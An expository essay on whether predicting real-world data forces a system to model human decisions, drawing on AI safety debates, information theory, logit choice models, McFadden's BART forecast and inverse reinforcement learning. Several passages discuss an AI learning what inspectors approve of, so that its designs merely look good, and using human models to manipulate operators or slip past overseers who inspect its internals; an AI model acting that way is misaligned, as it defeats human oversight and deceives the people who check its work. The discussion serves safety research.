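# Whether predicting real-world data requires modelling human decisions

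## The argument that good prediction requires human models

Much of what governments and companies forecast, such as traffic, electricity demand, share prices and orders for spare parts, depends on what people decide to do. A *predictor* is a system that learns from past data to give probabilities or estimates for data it has not yet seen. Its task is *world-facing* when the data are measurements of the real world rather than moves in a game or steps in a proof. If human decisions affect the measurements, it seems to follow that a system must contain some model of human beings to predict them well. Whether this follows matters to AI safety, because several researchers have proposed making powerful systems safer by keeping models of human beings out of them.

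A counter has recorded the bicycles crossing Seattle's Fremont Bridge since October 2012, and a sunny working day can bring upwards of 5,000. To train a predictor of the next day's total, a program scores each prediction against the actual count with a single number, the *loss*. The loss might be the size of the miss in bicycles, the square of the miss (which gives large misses more weight), or, for a predictor that gives probabilities, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true count. Training repeatedly adjusts the predictor's internal parameters to reduce the loss, without anyone having to specify which facts about the world the predictor should use.

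Suppose for simplicity that exactly 5,000 bicycles cross on every working day and 2,000 on every Saturday and Sunday. A predictor that always predicts the weekly average, about 4,140, is off by about 1,220 bicycles a day on average. A predictor with separate parameters for working days and weekends makes no errors. The improvement comes from a single fact about people, that many of them cycle to work and most do not work at weekends. The predictor does not need to contain this explanation, only one number for working days and another for weekends.

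Even that small table is a *human model* in the broad sense, which covers any part of a system that represents how people choose, think or react, from an average rate to a description of one person's beliefs. It is easy to show that good prediction requires a human model if an average counts as one, and much harder if the model has to include beliefs.

### Three steps and four ways to fail

The argument runs as follows.

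1. Human choices cause much of the variation in world-facing data.
2. A predictor can reach a lower loss only by capturing whatever in that variation is predictable.
3. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes a strong predictor towards representing human decisions.

Step 1 is an empirical claim that holds more for some data than for others. It holds for the bridge even when the weather seems to explain the count, because rain lowers the count through people's decisions to take the bus. Step 2 is nearly a tautology, since a predictor that uses a usable pattern in the data will do better than one that ignores it. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which moves from what would lower the loss to what the trained system contains. The *predictive pressure* to represent something is the reduction in loss that a predictor would gain by representing it. This pressure doesn't guarantee that the system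 will form the representation, because training has to find it and may instead find something simpler that does the same job.

Economics supplies a strong version of the claim. According to *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), objective variables can often describe the state of a physical system, but the state of an economy must also include its members' expectations, their perceptions of risk, and their beliefs about prices, policies and one another. People act on their beliefs, their actions change the economy, and the changed economy alters their beliefs. This is a plausible account of what a full description of an economy would contain, but predicting one number, such as next month's umbrella sales, does not require a full description.

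A similar theorem exists for agents, meaning systems that act in pursuit of goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent must acquire a model of its environment to reach a certain degree of flexibility in its behaviour. The result does not apply directly to predictors, which need not pursue goals. It also does not settle whether prediction requires modelling human decisions, because a model of an environment that includes people may represent them very coarsely.

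There are four places where the argument can break down, and the bridge illustrates all of them.

The effects of individual decisions may average out in aggregate data. For example, one cyclist might oversleep while another decides on a whim to ride. Among thousands of riders, such private reasons mostly cancel and barely change the total, so modelling them adds almost nothing to a prediction of that total.

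The human part may also be unpredictable. Suppose some friends agree over dinner to organise a mass ride the next morning, and the predictor's data contain no trace of the plan. Their decision changes the count a great deal, but step 2 doesn't cover this change because it concerns only variation that a predictor could have foreseen.

A crude summary of human behaviour may also be enough. A formula based on temperature, rainfall, the day of the week and public holidays might predict the count about as well as anything could. Such a formula would still be a human model, but it would represent people's behaviour as rates without modelling any individual person.

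Finally, a forecaster can treat the human decision as an assumption instead of predicting it. If the city council is due to vote on closing the cycle lane, the forecaster can produce one estimate for a closed lane and another for an open one, without modelling how the councillors will decide.

These cases weaken the argument to different degrees. Where choices cancel out or cannot be foreseen, there is no pressure to model them. Where a crude summary of the choices is enough, the argument holds, but its conclusion is less interesting, because the system models people only in the sense that a bus timetable does. Where the decision is supplied as an assumption, someone still has to think about people, but a person can do that instead of the system.

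### Why anyone would want to leave people out

In 2019 most research on making advanced AI safe relied on systems that learn what people want from their statements, behaviour or approval. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) called for more work on designs that do without models of humans. (Kumar was at the AI company DeepMind, and Garrabrant was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk.) In their central example, engineers have built an artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work, and want it to design the mass transit system of a new city. They are not sure it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data from an invented city, and then from stranger invented cities. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The engineers must then decide whether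 to use the system for the real city.

According to Kumar and Garrabrant, if a system does not model humans, a design that looks good to the engineers probably looks good because it is good. If the system does model humans, the design may look good because the system has learned what engineers approve of. For illustration, suppose a system proposes 100 designs, of which 20 are good and look good. If the system models only transit, 8 of the 80 bad designs might also look good by accident, so 20 of the 28 designs that pass inspection, or about 71%, would be good. If the system also models what impresses inspectors, 60 of the bad designs might look good, so only 20 of the 80 that pass, or 25%, would be good. The inspectors are equally careful in both cases, but in the second their approval is no longer independent evidence that a design is good.

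Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as the loss of an independent audit and express it in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. They admit that leaving out human models does not fully restore the audit. Engineers who reject a flawed design will adjust the system and try again, and repeating this enough times favours systems whose flaws the engineers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it operates between versions of the system rather than within its training.

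Their other main worry is that engineers trying to build a system that predicts people accurately may, through a small error, build one that uses its predictions to manipulate people. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that only a small change separates the two systems. A system without a model of people can still go badly wrong, but it would have a harder time working out which lies its operators would believe.

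One reader of the post doubted this and gave the example of a police analyst who fits a simple regression to predict which crimes detectives will solve. That regression is surely not close in design space to a machine for committing the perfect crime. But the objection is weaker than it seems, because both of Kumar and Garrabrant's worries require a model rich enough to represent how people judge and where they err. A regression on crime records doesn't represent these things, and neither does the table of weekday and weekend bicycles. The danger depends on how detailed the human model is, so we can conclude very little about safety from the bare claim that prediction requires "a human model".

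### Leaks

*Thoughts on Human Models* also gives some support to the opposing case, conceding that even tasks which seem independent of people reveal some information about them. A transit network exists to carry passengers, so it is difficult to state a transit problem without describing something passengers do. Even abstract puzzles carry a little information about whoever set them. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system which learns in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one which learns from human text and video. That is no doubt right, but it is little help to someone who needs to predict tomorrow's traffic.

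Paul Christiano (2021) reached a similar view in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. He asked whether developers could hide facts about humans from a question-answering system to stop it from predicting what a human would say when it should report what is true. He thought some leakage was inevitable, because human artefacts reveal how their makers reason and which concepts come naturally to them. He thought moderate leakage might be harmless, but he was more troubled by a safety method that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that gets steadily better at working things out.

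An older design shows how much the exclusion would have to cover. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI safety, describes an AI that understands material objects and technology but may model minds only in a few simple, approved ways. Such a system would need a reliable way to detect every time it was modelling a human or anything that humans partly affect. This might be manageable for a system that works on protein structures, but humans partly affect nearly everything a world-facing predictor would model, including bicycle counts and share prices. In a comment on the Arbital page, Christiano wrote that it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety.

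One way to avoid modelling human decisions is not to train a system to predict real-world data. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a design called STEM AI, which developers would train only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal workings to check that it modelled nothing else. Hubinger expects such a system to be much less able to deceive people than one with detailed knowledge of them, and still able to bring large benefits, such as curing diseases. However, he notes that it might build further models that do represent the outside world, and that it could not help align AI with human wishes, because its safety depends on its not modelling humans. STEM AI is not a counterexample to the three-step argument, and if anything assumes its conclusion, since the design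 avoids the kind of data to which the argument applies.

### The task and the overseer

In February 2021 Garrabrant discussed the matter with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind who had doubted the 2019 proposal from the start. Shah's original objection was that a useful AI system needs a great deal of information to know exactly what people want from it, and that a system that has understood all that information already has a human model, though perhaps an implicit one.

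In the conversation, Shah argued that human modelling is a matter of degree and proposed placing systems on a scale from 0 to 10. He claimed that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on the task its developers set it, and much less on the source of the feedback that trains it. He conceded that when people judge how a system reasons as well as what it concludes, their judgements give it information about people. He said this might multiply the human information tenfold for a system that does physics (a figure he admitted to making up), but would add perhaps 1% for one that does sales or marketing, because that task already involves so much information about people.

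Bridge traffic is a clear example of Shah's claim because the feedback comes from a counter rather than a human judge. Anything the predictor learns about people, it learns because the traffic consists of people's journeys. Developers who removed human feedback to keep human models out would therefore remove only the smaller source of them, and leave the larger one, which is the data being predicted.

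Garrabrant's reply differed from what he and Kumar had written two years earlier. His main reason for avoiding human models was now that overseers could more easily check for their complete absence. Suppose overseers can look inside a system, imperfectly, and must decide whether it is doing something forbidden. If all thought about humans is forbidden, they only need to distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people, which Garrabrant believed might be feasible after twenty years of serious effort. If the system may model people but not manipulate them, overseers must distinguish two activities that draw on the same knowledge, and he saw no hope of that. Shah agreed that the second distinction was harder to draw, but he was much more optimistic about oversight in general and thought a plan without human models was unlikely to succeed.

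Garrabrant's line has the advantage of simplicity, but predicting real-world data removes that advantage. Applied strictly, the line rules out a predictor that knows people commute on Mondays. If the overseers relax it to allow that knowledge, they must decide how much more to allow, which requires the fine judgement the line was meant to spare them. Whether they can make that judgement depends on how much detail about people good prediction requires.

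The question still matters for proposals to build predictors without goals, such as Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI as a system that explains the world from observations and does not act in it, and holds that a system can model agents, including humans, without being one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version and says explicitly that the predictor should model people's planning and deception. The predictor's training data would record most human statements as claims that somebody made, to be explained like any other event, and training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. The case for safety therefore rests on the predictor having no goals. Bengio and colleagues note that this does not stop anyone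 from building the predictor into an agent, which would then have the knowledge of people that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to withhold.

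## How prediction error rewards information about people

How much a predictor learns about people depends first on how much that knowledge would reduce its loss. This reduction has an exact formula for the two most common losses. Let Y be the quantity to predict, such as tomorrow's bicycle count, and let X be the information the predictor already uses, such as the weather forecast. Let H be the human state, meaning people's decisions, intentions and beliefs that are relevant to Y. The predictive pressure to represent H is the lowest average loss any predictor could reach with X alone, minus the lowest any predictor could reach with both X and H.

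### The gain under log loss

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. (With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.) Suppose that when X has the value x, each outcome y has the true probability p(y|x), and the predictor gives it the probability q(y|x). The expected loss, summed over the outcomes, splits in two:

−Σ p(y|x) ln q(y|x) = −Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x) + Σ p(y|x) ln [p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

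No predictor can change the first term on the right, which measures how uncertain Y remains given x. The other term is never negative, and it vanishes only when q equals p. The best predictor therefore gives the true probabilities, and its loss, averaged over x, is the *conditional entropy* of Y given X. The same reasoning applies to a predictor that also has H, whose lowest loss is the average of −ln p(Y|X,H). Subtracting one from the other gives the gain:

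average of ln [p(Y|X,H) / p(Y|X)] = I(Y;H|X)

This quantity is the *conditional mutual information* between Y and H given X. It measures how much somebody who already knows X learns about Y from H. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) derive the same identity for any model input in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, to measure how much each input contributes to the model's accuracy.

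Suppose that, given the weather forecast, there is a 50% chance that the bridge will be busy tomorrow, and that a large cycling club is equally likely to ride or stay at home. The chance of a busy day is 90% if the club rides and 10% if it doesn't. Without information about the club's decision, the best predictor assigns a 50% chance and has an average loss of 0.693 nats. With that information, the average loss falls to 0.325 nats. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the pressure to represent the decision.

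The gain from representing a decision separately depends heavily on what X already contains. If X includes the club's published calendar and the club always follows it, representing the club's decision separately does not improve the prediction, although the decision still causes the bridge to fill. Covert and colleagues point out that if two useful inputs are perfectly correlated, removing either one alone does not worsen the prediction, so a test that removes inputs one at a time will make both look unimportant.

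The opposite can also happen. Suppose the club picks one of two routes at random, the city closes one of the two at random, and the ride takes place only if the chosen route is open. Given only the club's choice or only the closure, the chance of a ride is one half, but knowing both determines whether it takes place. The choice by itself has no mutual information with the outcome, yet it reduces expected log loss by 0.693 nats for a predictor that knows which route the city has closed.

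Log loss is arguably the right measure of how much information about people improves a prediction. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) starts from the modest requirement that re-encoding the target, without losing anything relevant to the extra information, must not make that information look more valuable. The paper proves that for targets with three or more possible values, mutual information, which is the gain under log loss, is the only measure of gain that meets this requirement, up to a constant factor. Squared error does not meet it, because it rewards the same knowledge about people differently if a forecaster records demand on a logarithmic scale.

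### The gain under squared error

Many forecasters use squared error anyway. The best single-number forecast is then the average of Y given what the predictor has, and the lowest loss is the variance that remains around that average. Writing E for an average and Var for a variance, the gain from H is

E[Var(Y|X)] − E[Var(Y|X,H)] = E[Var(E[Y|X,H] | X)]

The equality follows from the law of total variance. The right-hand side measures how much the best forecast would change if a forecaster who already knew X also learned H. Squared error therefore rewards only knowledge that changes the forecast. Learning that the club will vote tonight on tomorrow's ride might leave the expected count at 5,000 while making both 4,000 and 6,000 much more likely. That knowledge would reduce the forecaster's expected log loss but not their expected squared error.

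An invented example shows how far the pressure can fall below people's share of the variation. The daily electricity demand of a town has a variance of 100. Weather, which the predictor observes, accounts for 60, human choices for 30 and other causes for 10, and the three are independent. A calendar of weekdays and holidays captures 24 of the human 30. Of the remaining 6, the available data could predict only 2. If the errors follow normal distributions, the gain in log loss is half the logarithm of the ratio between the unexplained variance before and after. (Jiao and colleagues trace this kind of ratio to the econometrician John Geweke, who used its logarithm to measure how far one time series helps to predict another.)

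| What the predictor uses | Unexplained variance | Gain over the row above (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | |
| Weather | 40 | 0.458 |
| Weather and calendar | 16 | 0.458 |
| The above, and all else that data reveal about people | 14 | 0.067 |
| The above, and people's actual choices | 10 | 0.168 |

The calendar gives the same gain as the weather because each divides the unexplained variance by 2.5. Everything else that can be learned about people from the data adds little. It reduces the variance from 16 to 14, a gain of half of ln(16/14), or about 0.067 nats, and the typical miss from 4 units to 3.74. No predictor can reach the last row, because that would require knowing decisions that have left no trace in the data. Although people cause 30% of the variance in this town, there is therefore little pressure to model them in more detail than a calendar does.

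Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) review attempts to estimate such limits for real data in *Predictability of Complex Systems*. They observe that when the best existing method is already close to the limit, further work on it is of little use, even if its accuracy is low. A calendar model of this town would be in that position.

### What an optimal predictor may forget

The gain formula measures the size of the gain but does not identify which facts about people a predictor must retain to achieve it. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, answer this question for a predictor that forecasts a series from its own past. They group together all histories that give the same probabilities for every possible future, and call each group a *causal state*.

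Statisticians call a summary of data *sufficient* if it keeps everything in the data that bears on the quantity of interest, and *minimal* if one can compute it from any other sufficient summary. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states are both. A predictor that merges two causal states must forecast with a blend of their probabilities, and a blend is more uncertain than its parts are on average. In the cycling club example, merging the days when the club rides with the days when it stays at home raises the prediction error by exactly the 0.368 nats. Any predictor as accurate as one that uses the causal states must therefore keep them apart. It may subdivide them further, but this uses more memory and improves no forecast, because pasts in the same causal state give the same probabilities for what comes later.

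In the simplified bridge example, 5,000 bicycles cross on every working day and 2,000 on Saturdays and Sundays. To predict only tomorrow's count, a predictor has to sort histories into two groups, according to whether tomorrow is a working day. Predicting the next two days takes four groups, because Thursdays, Fridays and Saturdays are each followed by a different pair of counts. Three days require five groups, and five days require all seven. Longer horizons add no more groups, so the causal states of this series are the seven days of the week. An optimal predictor must keep track of the day, but it needs no other information about Seattle's cyclists, including the fact that they have jobs.

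This is a minimum, and a real predictor may retain much more. The minimum can also be high. If two histories differ only in what a central banker has come to believe, and the belief will affect interest rates next year, an optimal predictor of interest rates must distinguish the two histories. It could do so with a bare label, however, since the theorem concerns which cases a predictor distinguishes and places no demand on how it represents them. (Trained networks do retain some distinctions that matter only later, as Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found in small models trained to predict the next symbol.)

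Shalizi and Crutchfield also assume that the exact probabilities are available, that they never change, and that the predictor uses only the series' past values. The second assumption is the hardest to accept for data about people. A predictor that had learned the working week perfectly in 2019 would have been wrong about it by spring 2020, because the pandemic changed how people worked.

### Why a finite model leaves small gains alone

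Trained systems are not optimal predictors, and one may fail to pick up a gain as small as 0.067 nats, partly because its capacity is limited. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) analyses how a neural network divides its internal dimensions among features, which are properties of the input that it could use. Each feature receives between zero and one dimension, and the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. At the lowest loss, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every partly represented feature. A feature keeps a whole dimension if a little more capacity would still reduce the loss by more than that amount, and it gets none if even its first small amount of capacity would reduce the loss by less.

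Scherlis and colleagues work this out exactly for a toy network. Let λ be the marginal value of the network's capacity, and let k be the *kurtosis* of the features, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare, large values. When k is above 3, the network does not represent any feature whose importance is below 2λ/(k − 1). This cut-off is λ/2 when k is 5 and λ/10 when k is 21. It falls because features that are usually near zero can share dimensions without interfering much, so the network can represent them even when they are less important. Strikes, festivals and panics are features of this kind, so the result matters for human behaviour. When k is 3 or less, features do not share dimensions, and the network represents only as many features as it has dimensions, starting with the most important.

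Limited data have a similar effect. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule of thumb, penalizes each fitted parameter by half the natural logarithm of the number of observations. In the invented town, the extra knowledge about people improves prediction by about 24 nats over a year of daily data, and the penalty is about 3 nats per parameter. A richer model of people could therefore add only about eight parameters before the penalty outweighed the improvement. With ten years of data, it could add about 59.

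A predictor with limited computing power doesn't use everything its data implies, so X in the formula has to stand for the information that the predictor already *uses*. If X meant all the data it receives, nothing the predictor worked out from X could add any mutual information, because X already implied it. The formula would then leave out most of what training achieves, which is working things out from the data.

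In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) deal with this by defining information relative to an observer with limited computing power. A good pseudorandom number generator follows a short rule, but an observer with realistic computing power who lacks the seed cannot distinguish its output from coin tosses. Similarly, the 4 units of human variance that no available data can predict are noise for every predictor, and the 2 that data can predict may still be noise for one with too little computing power.

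Finzi and colleagues also show that limited computing power can lead a predictor to learn more concepts. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could just run the rules, but a limited one does better to learn the kinds of moving object that appear on the grid and how they behave. Nobody could predict a city by simulating the physics of its inhabitants, so a predictor with limited computing power might find "commuter", or even "frightened investor", a useful concept that takes little computation. The theory equally allows that a rate per thousand inhabitants might take even less.

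### What raises the pressure

More capable predictors face more pressure to represent people, partly because they make fewer errors of other kinds. Suppose better modelling of everything else in the town cuts the variance from other causes from 10 to 2. The same knowledge about people, which removes 2 units of variance, now reduces the unexplained variance from 8 to 6. The gain under log loss rises from 0.067 to 0.144 nats, while the gain under squared error remains 2.

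Larger models also have room for less important features. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons whose activity matched across separately trained models. In language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matching neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore had about three to five times as many matches. The matching neurons also became more specialised as models grew, shifting towards domains such as code and mathematics.

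Dravid and colleagues explain this with an account of limited capacity like that of Scherlis and colleagues, in which a larger network can give more features their own neuron. This supports the idea that a larger model will learn what a smaller one ignored. But Dravid and colleagues did not look specifically for facts about people, and their explanation assumes that the total number of features grows with the network, which they did not measure.

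A predictor must make more distinctions when its horizon is longer, as the bridge showed. Something similar holds for agents. *General agents contain world models* bounds the error in an agent's implicit model of its environment, and the bound tightens as the agent succeeds more often and at goals with more steps. If an agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on every goal of up to 51 steps, and an action leads to some result half the time, the agent's behaviour must encode that probability to within about 0.105. If the result follows only 1% of the time, the permitted error is about 0.021, twice the probability itself, so the agent could treat the result as impossible and stay within the bound. One can recover no model of the environment from the behaviour of an agent that optimises only for the immediate result of its next action.

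*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. This case is relevant to human intentions, which can't be observed directly. The paper also shows that the result holds for agents that have mastered far fewer goals than the original result required.

For pure predictors, which neither result covers, a longer horizon can also reduce the reward for information about people. There is no useful weather forecast a month ahead, so the 60 units of variance due to weather become unexplained again. Even if the 2 units due to people were still predictable, predicting them would reduce the unexplained variance only from 76 to 74, a gain of 0.013 nats. A longer horizon therefore raises the pressure to model people only where facts about them stay predictable for longer than the other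 sources of variance.

Training on varied data has a clearer effect, which is to favour information that many targets share. Suppose a developer trains one predictor on 50 series from the same town, including bus journeys, restaurant bookings and water use, and averages the loss over all of them. If a quirk of the water meters helps with only one series, averaging divides the gain by 50. A fact about when the townspeople are at home that lowers the loss on every series by 0.067 nats also lowers the average by 0.067 nats, and the predictor needs to represent it only once. In data about towns, the shared information is very often about people.

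### Mutual information as a test for human modelling

The pressure to model people depends on what a predictor would gain from information about them. Someone who wants to keep human models out of a system also needs to know what the system contains, and mutual information is a natural candidate for measuring that too. In his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant suggested that overseers might be able to check little more than whether a system shared mutual information with humans.

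In the discussion that followed, Donald Hobson objected that this sets too low a bar for calling something a model of humans. He is surely right, because a table of sunrise times shares information with when people get up, and nobody would call it a human model. Hobson suggested a measure closer to mutual information *conditional on* physics and other background facts about the universe. This excludes the sunrise table, which adds no information about people for someone who already knows the position of the sun. Garrabrant replied that he had meant mutual information only as something in the spirit of the check he had in mind, not as the actual measure.

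Suppose a predictor of the town's demand gains the full 0.067 nats, and the extra data bear on demand only through people's choices. The conditional version then implies that the predictor's internal state carries at least 0.067 nats per day about those choices beyond what weather and calendar reveal, because no processing can extract more about demand than the state contains about the choices. The predictor therefore contains information about people, though it need contain only about a tenth of a bit per day.

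The result then depends on which facts are treated as background. If they include the calendar, a predictor that knows the working week perfectly counts as having no model of people. If they include the complete physical state of the world, and that state determines what people do, then every system does. A system that deduced human psychology from biology and physics would too, even though it might understand people better than anyone, because its conclusions would add no Shannon information to the premises. Garrabrant seems to have had this kind of difficulty in mind when he said that the right concept might be a "logical" mutual information that nobody had yet invented. Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure that does include what an observer gains by deduction, but it measures how much structure the observer can learn from data on any subject, not just people.

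The amount of information a system holds about people also doesn't measure what worried Kumar and Garrabrant. A system that stored the birthdays of a million people would hold about 8.5 million bits about humans but no information about how any of them thinks. A rule for predicting which false assurances an inspector will believe might take only a few hundred bits.

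## Levels of human modelling, from population statistics to theory of mind

A more useful way to compare human models than counting bits is by the questions they can answer, which depend on what they store. On that basis they form a ladder of six levels:

1. Population rates and calendar patterns
2. Response functions, which relate behaviour to a condition such as price
3. Choice models, which divide people among alternatives
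4. Inferred goals, which explain a series of actions by what the person was trying to achieve
5. Strategic reasoning, which covers people's guesses about what other people will do
6. Theory of mind, which represents what a particular person believes and wants

An imaginary city illustrates all six. Between 7 and 9 a.m. on a workday, about 5,000 drivers cross its river by the Old Bridge, 3,000 by the New Bridge and 2,000 by a tunnel. One Sunday night, engineers find a crack in the Old Bridge and close it, and a predictor has to forecast Monday's traffic.

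### Rates and response functions

A level-1 model stores averages. To forecast a Monday, it looks up the mean count for that crossing, weekday and hour, perhaps with separate entries for school holidays. This predicts tunnel traffic very well on an ordinary Monday. On this Monday, it predicts 5,000 cars on a closed bridge, because nothing in the table links the count to people's reasons for crossing.

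A level-2 model stores a *response function*, a fitted rule for how a population's behaviour changes with some condition. The best-known example is the price elasticity, the percentage change in demand that follows a 1% change in price. If the elasticity ε is constant, traffic Q depends on the toll P as

Q = A·P^ε

where A is a constant fitted to past data. Suppose the Old Bridge charges a toll, and past increases imply an elasticity of −0.3. If the city raised the toll by 10%, the formula would predict about 2.8% fewer cars, or 4,860 instead of 5,000.

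The elasticity formula cannot predict the effect of closing the bridge. If a planner represents the closure as a toll a thousand times the present one, the formula still predicts 630 cars on the bridge, and it does not predict where the other cars will go. Even for ordinary tolls, the elasticity may not last, because a new policy can change the expectations behind people's responses (economists call this the Lucas critique).

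### Choices among alternatives

A level-3 model stores how much people value the attributes of their options, such as minutes and money. The standard version is the *logit* model. It gives each alternative i a utility Vᵢ, computed from its attributes, and predicts that a person will choose it with probability

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Vₖ)

where the sum runs over all the available alternatives. Daniel McFadden, an economist at Berkeley, devised his version in 1965, when a graduate student asked for help in analysing how California's highway department chose routes for freeways. McFadden (2001), in *Decisiones económicas*, the Spanish edition of his Nobel lecture, recalls making the utility a weighted sum of measurements such as construction cost, route length and the parkland a route would take. The student finished her thesis before his program for fitting the weights was running.

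The formula follows from a theory of how people choose, which the Nobel Prize committee (2000) set out in its account of McFadden's work. Each person takes the alternative with the highest total utility, Vᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ stands for everything about the person's tastes that the analyst cannot observe. If these unobserved parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long upper tail, the logit formula gives the share of people who choose each alternative. Psychologists had treated choice itself as partly random, but McFadden treated every choice as fully determined and attributed the randomness to the analyst's ignorance.

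Suppose that in the imaginary city each extra minute lowers utility by 0.1, and that the New Bridge takes 5 minutes longer than the Old Bridge and the tunnel takes 9 minutes longer. The exponentials are then 1, 0.61 and 0.41, which give shares of about 50%, 30% and 20%, matching the observed shares. To forecast Monday's traffic, the model drops the Old Bridge from the sum. If all 10,000 drivers still travel, about 6,000 will take the New Bridge and 4,000 the tunnel. The model can make this forecast even if no bridge has ever closed before.

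The forecast is flawed because, in the logit formula, the ratio between two alternatives' shares is the same whatever else is available, so the New Bridge keeps its 3-to-2 lead over the tunnel. The Nobel Prize committee noted that this is implausible when some alternatives are close substitutes. If the two bridges stand side by side and the tunnel is across town, 4,500 of the 5,000 displaced drivers might move to the New Bridge, not the 3,000 the model predicts. McFadden and others later relaxed the assumption with nested logit models, which group similar alternatives, and mixed logit models, which average over people with different tastes and can approximate any well-behaved model of this family.

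### A forecast for a railway nobody had ridden

The logit model had a famous early test on BART, the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway around San Francisco. McFadden began planning the test in 1971, when the railway was still under construction, so there was no ridership data to extrapolate from.

McFadden's project took as its motto "Zones don't travel; people travel." As he explained in ACCESS Magazine (2002), planners at the time relied mainly on gravity models, which are in effect level-2 models of a whole city. A gravity model divides the city into zones and, by analogy with the attraction between two bodies, makes the flow of travellers between two zones proportional to the zones' sizes and inversely proportional to the travel time between them. It can estimate how many extra trips a faster road would bring. But grouping people into zones discards facts such as whether a traveller has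 a car available, and the model can't represent a new kind of transport well.

His group surveyed how people travelled to work before the trains ran and fitted a logit model to the data. The researchers then added BART as another alternative, described by its attributes, and calculated how likely each of 631 people was to take it to work. They compared these probabilities with how the same people travelled to work in 1975.

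| Way of travelling to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

In 1973, the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. BART's own initial forecast of total ridership in 1975 was also too high, at 258,500 against an actual 131,400, according to ACCESS Magazine.

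McFadden admitted that his group was lucky to come so close. The prediction for BART had a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so an outcome of 4% or 8% would not have been surprising, though the official forecast of 15% was still about three and a half standard errors from the prediction. Some errors also cancelled out. In ACCESS Magazine he wrote that the model had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would take the bus once BART was running. The comparison was also a little unfair to gravity models, because the official forecast drew on them only loosely and added what he called "a dollop of BART boosterism".

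The 6.3% forecast was also conditional on the BART service available to each person after the opening, so it tested the model's account of people's choices, not anyone's ability to foresee the service. Even so, the model predicted a roughly correct figure for a railway that nobody had yet used. It could do this because people's earlier travel by car and bus had shown how they valued time and money.

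The model was much less accurate about individuals, as one would expect when so much about each person is unobserved. McFadden's figures imply that it gave the 39 people who took BART an average probability of only 29% of taking it, compared with 4% for people who drove alone.

### Goals inferred from routes

Choosing a crossing is one decision, but a drive across a city involves dozens of turns, and each turn makes sense only given the driver's destination. A level-4 model stores the quantities that people seem to be trying to minimise and derives whole sequences of actions from them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring these quantities from observed behaviour.

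Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose satellite positioning devices recorded over 100,000 miles of driving on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. In their model the cost of a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as its miles of each type of road and its number of hard left turns. The probability of a route is

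P(route) = exp(−cost of route) / Σ exp(−cost of each possible route)

where the sum runs over routes between the same two places. This is the logit formula with whole routes as the alternatives.

Many sets of weights can explain the same driving. If every weight were zero, for example, all routes would be equally good and any observed route would fit the model. Ziebart and colleagues resolve this ambiguity with the principle of maximum entropy. They choose the most even probability distribution over routes that still matches the drivers' average features.

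The fitting procedure repeats two steps, starting from arbitrary weights. First, a program calculates how often drivers with those weights would use each road, working backwards from the destination and forwards from the origin to avoid listing every route. It then raises the penalty on any feature that the modelled drivers use more than the real drivers do, and lowers the penalty on any that they use less. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. For the same set of trips, the fitted model's expected interstate mileage and number of bridge crossings should match those totals.

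When the program knew only where a trip began and ended, its most likely route shared 78.79% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.38% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* added features such as time of day and traffic reports, and compared the resulting model with a level-1 model that stored how often drivers had taken each turn on the way to each part of the city. The model with inferred costs now matched 82.6% of the distance, compared with 62.5% for the table of past turns. The gap was smaller at single intersections, where the model predicted 93.2% of turns and the best table 86.2%. The model still predicted 91.0% without the extra features, so they explain only part of that gap.

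When Ziebart and colleagues divided the map into four million possible destinations instead of treating it as one, the table's accuracy at intersections fell from 85.8% to 59.3%, because too few past trips matched any one destination. The richer human model needs far less data because it uses a few dozen parameters that apply everywhere, rather than a separate record for every corner.

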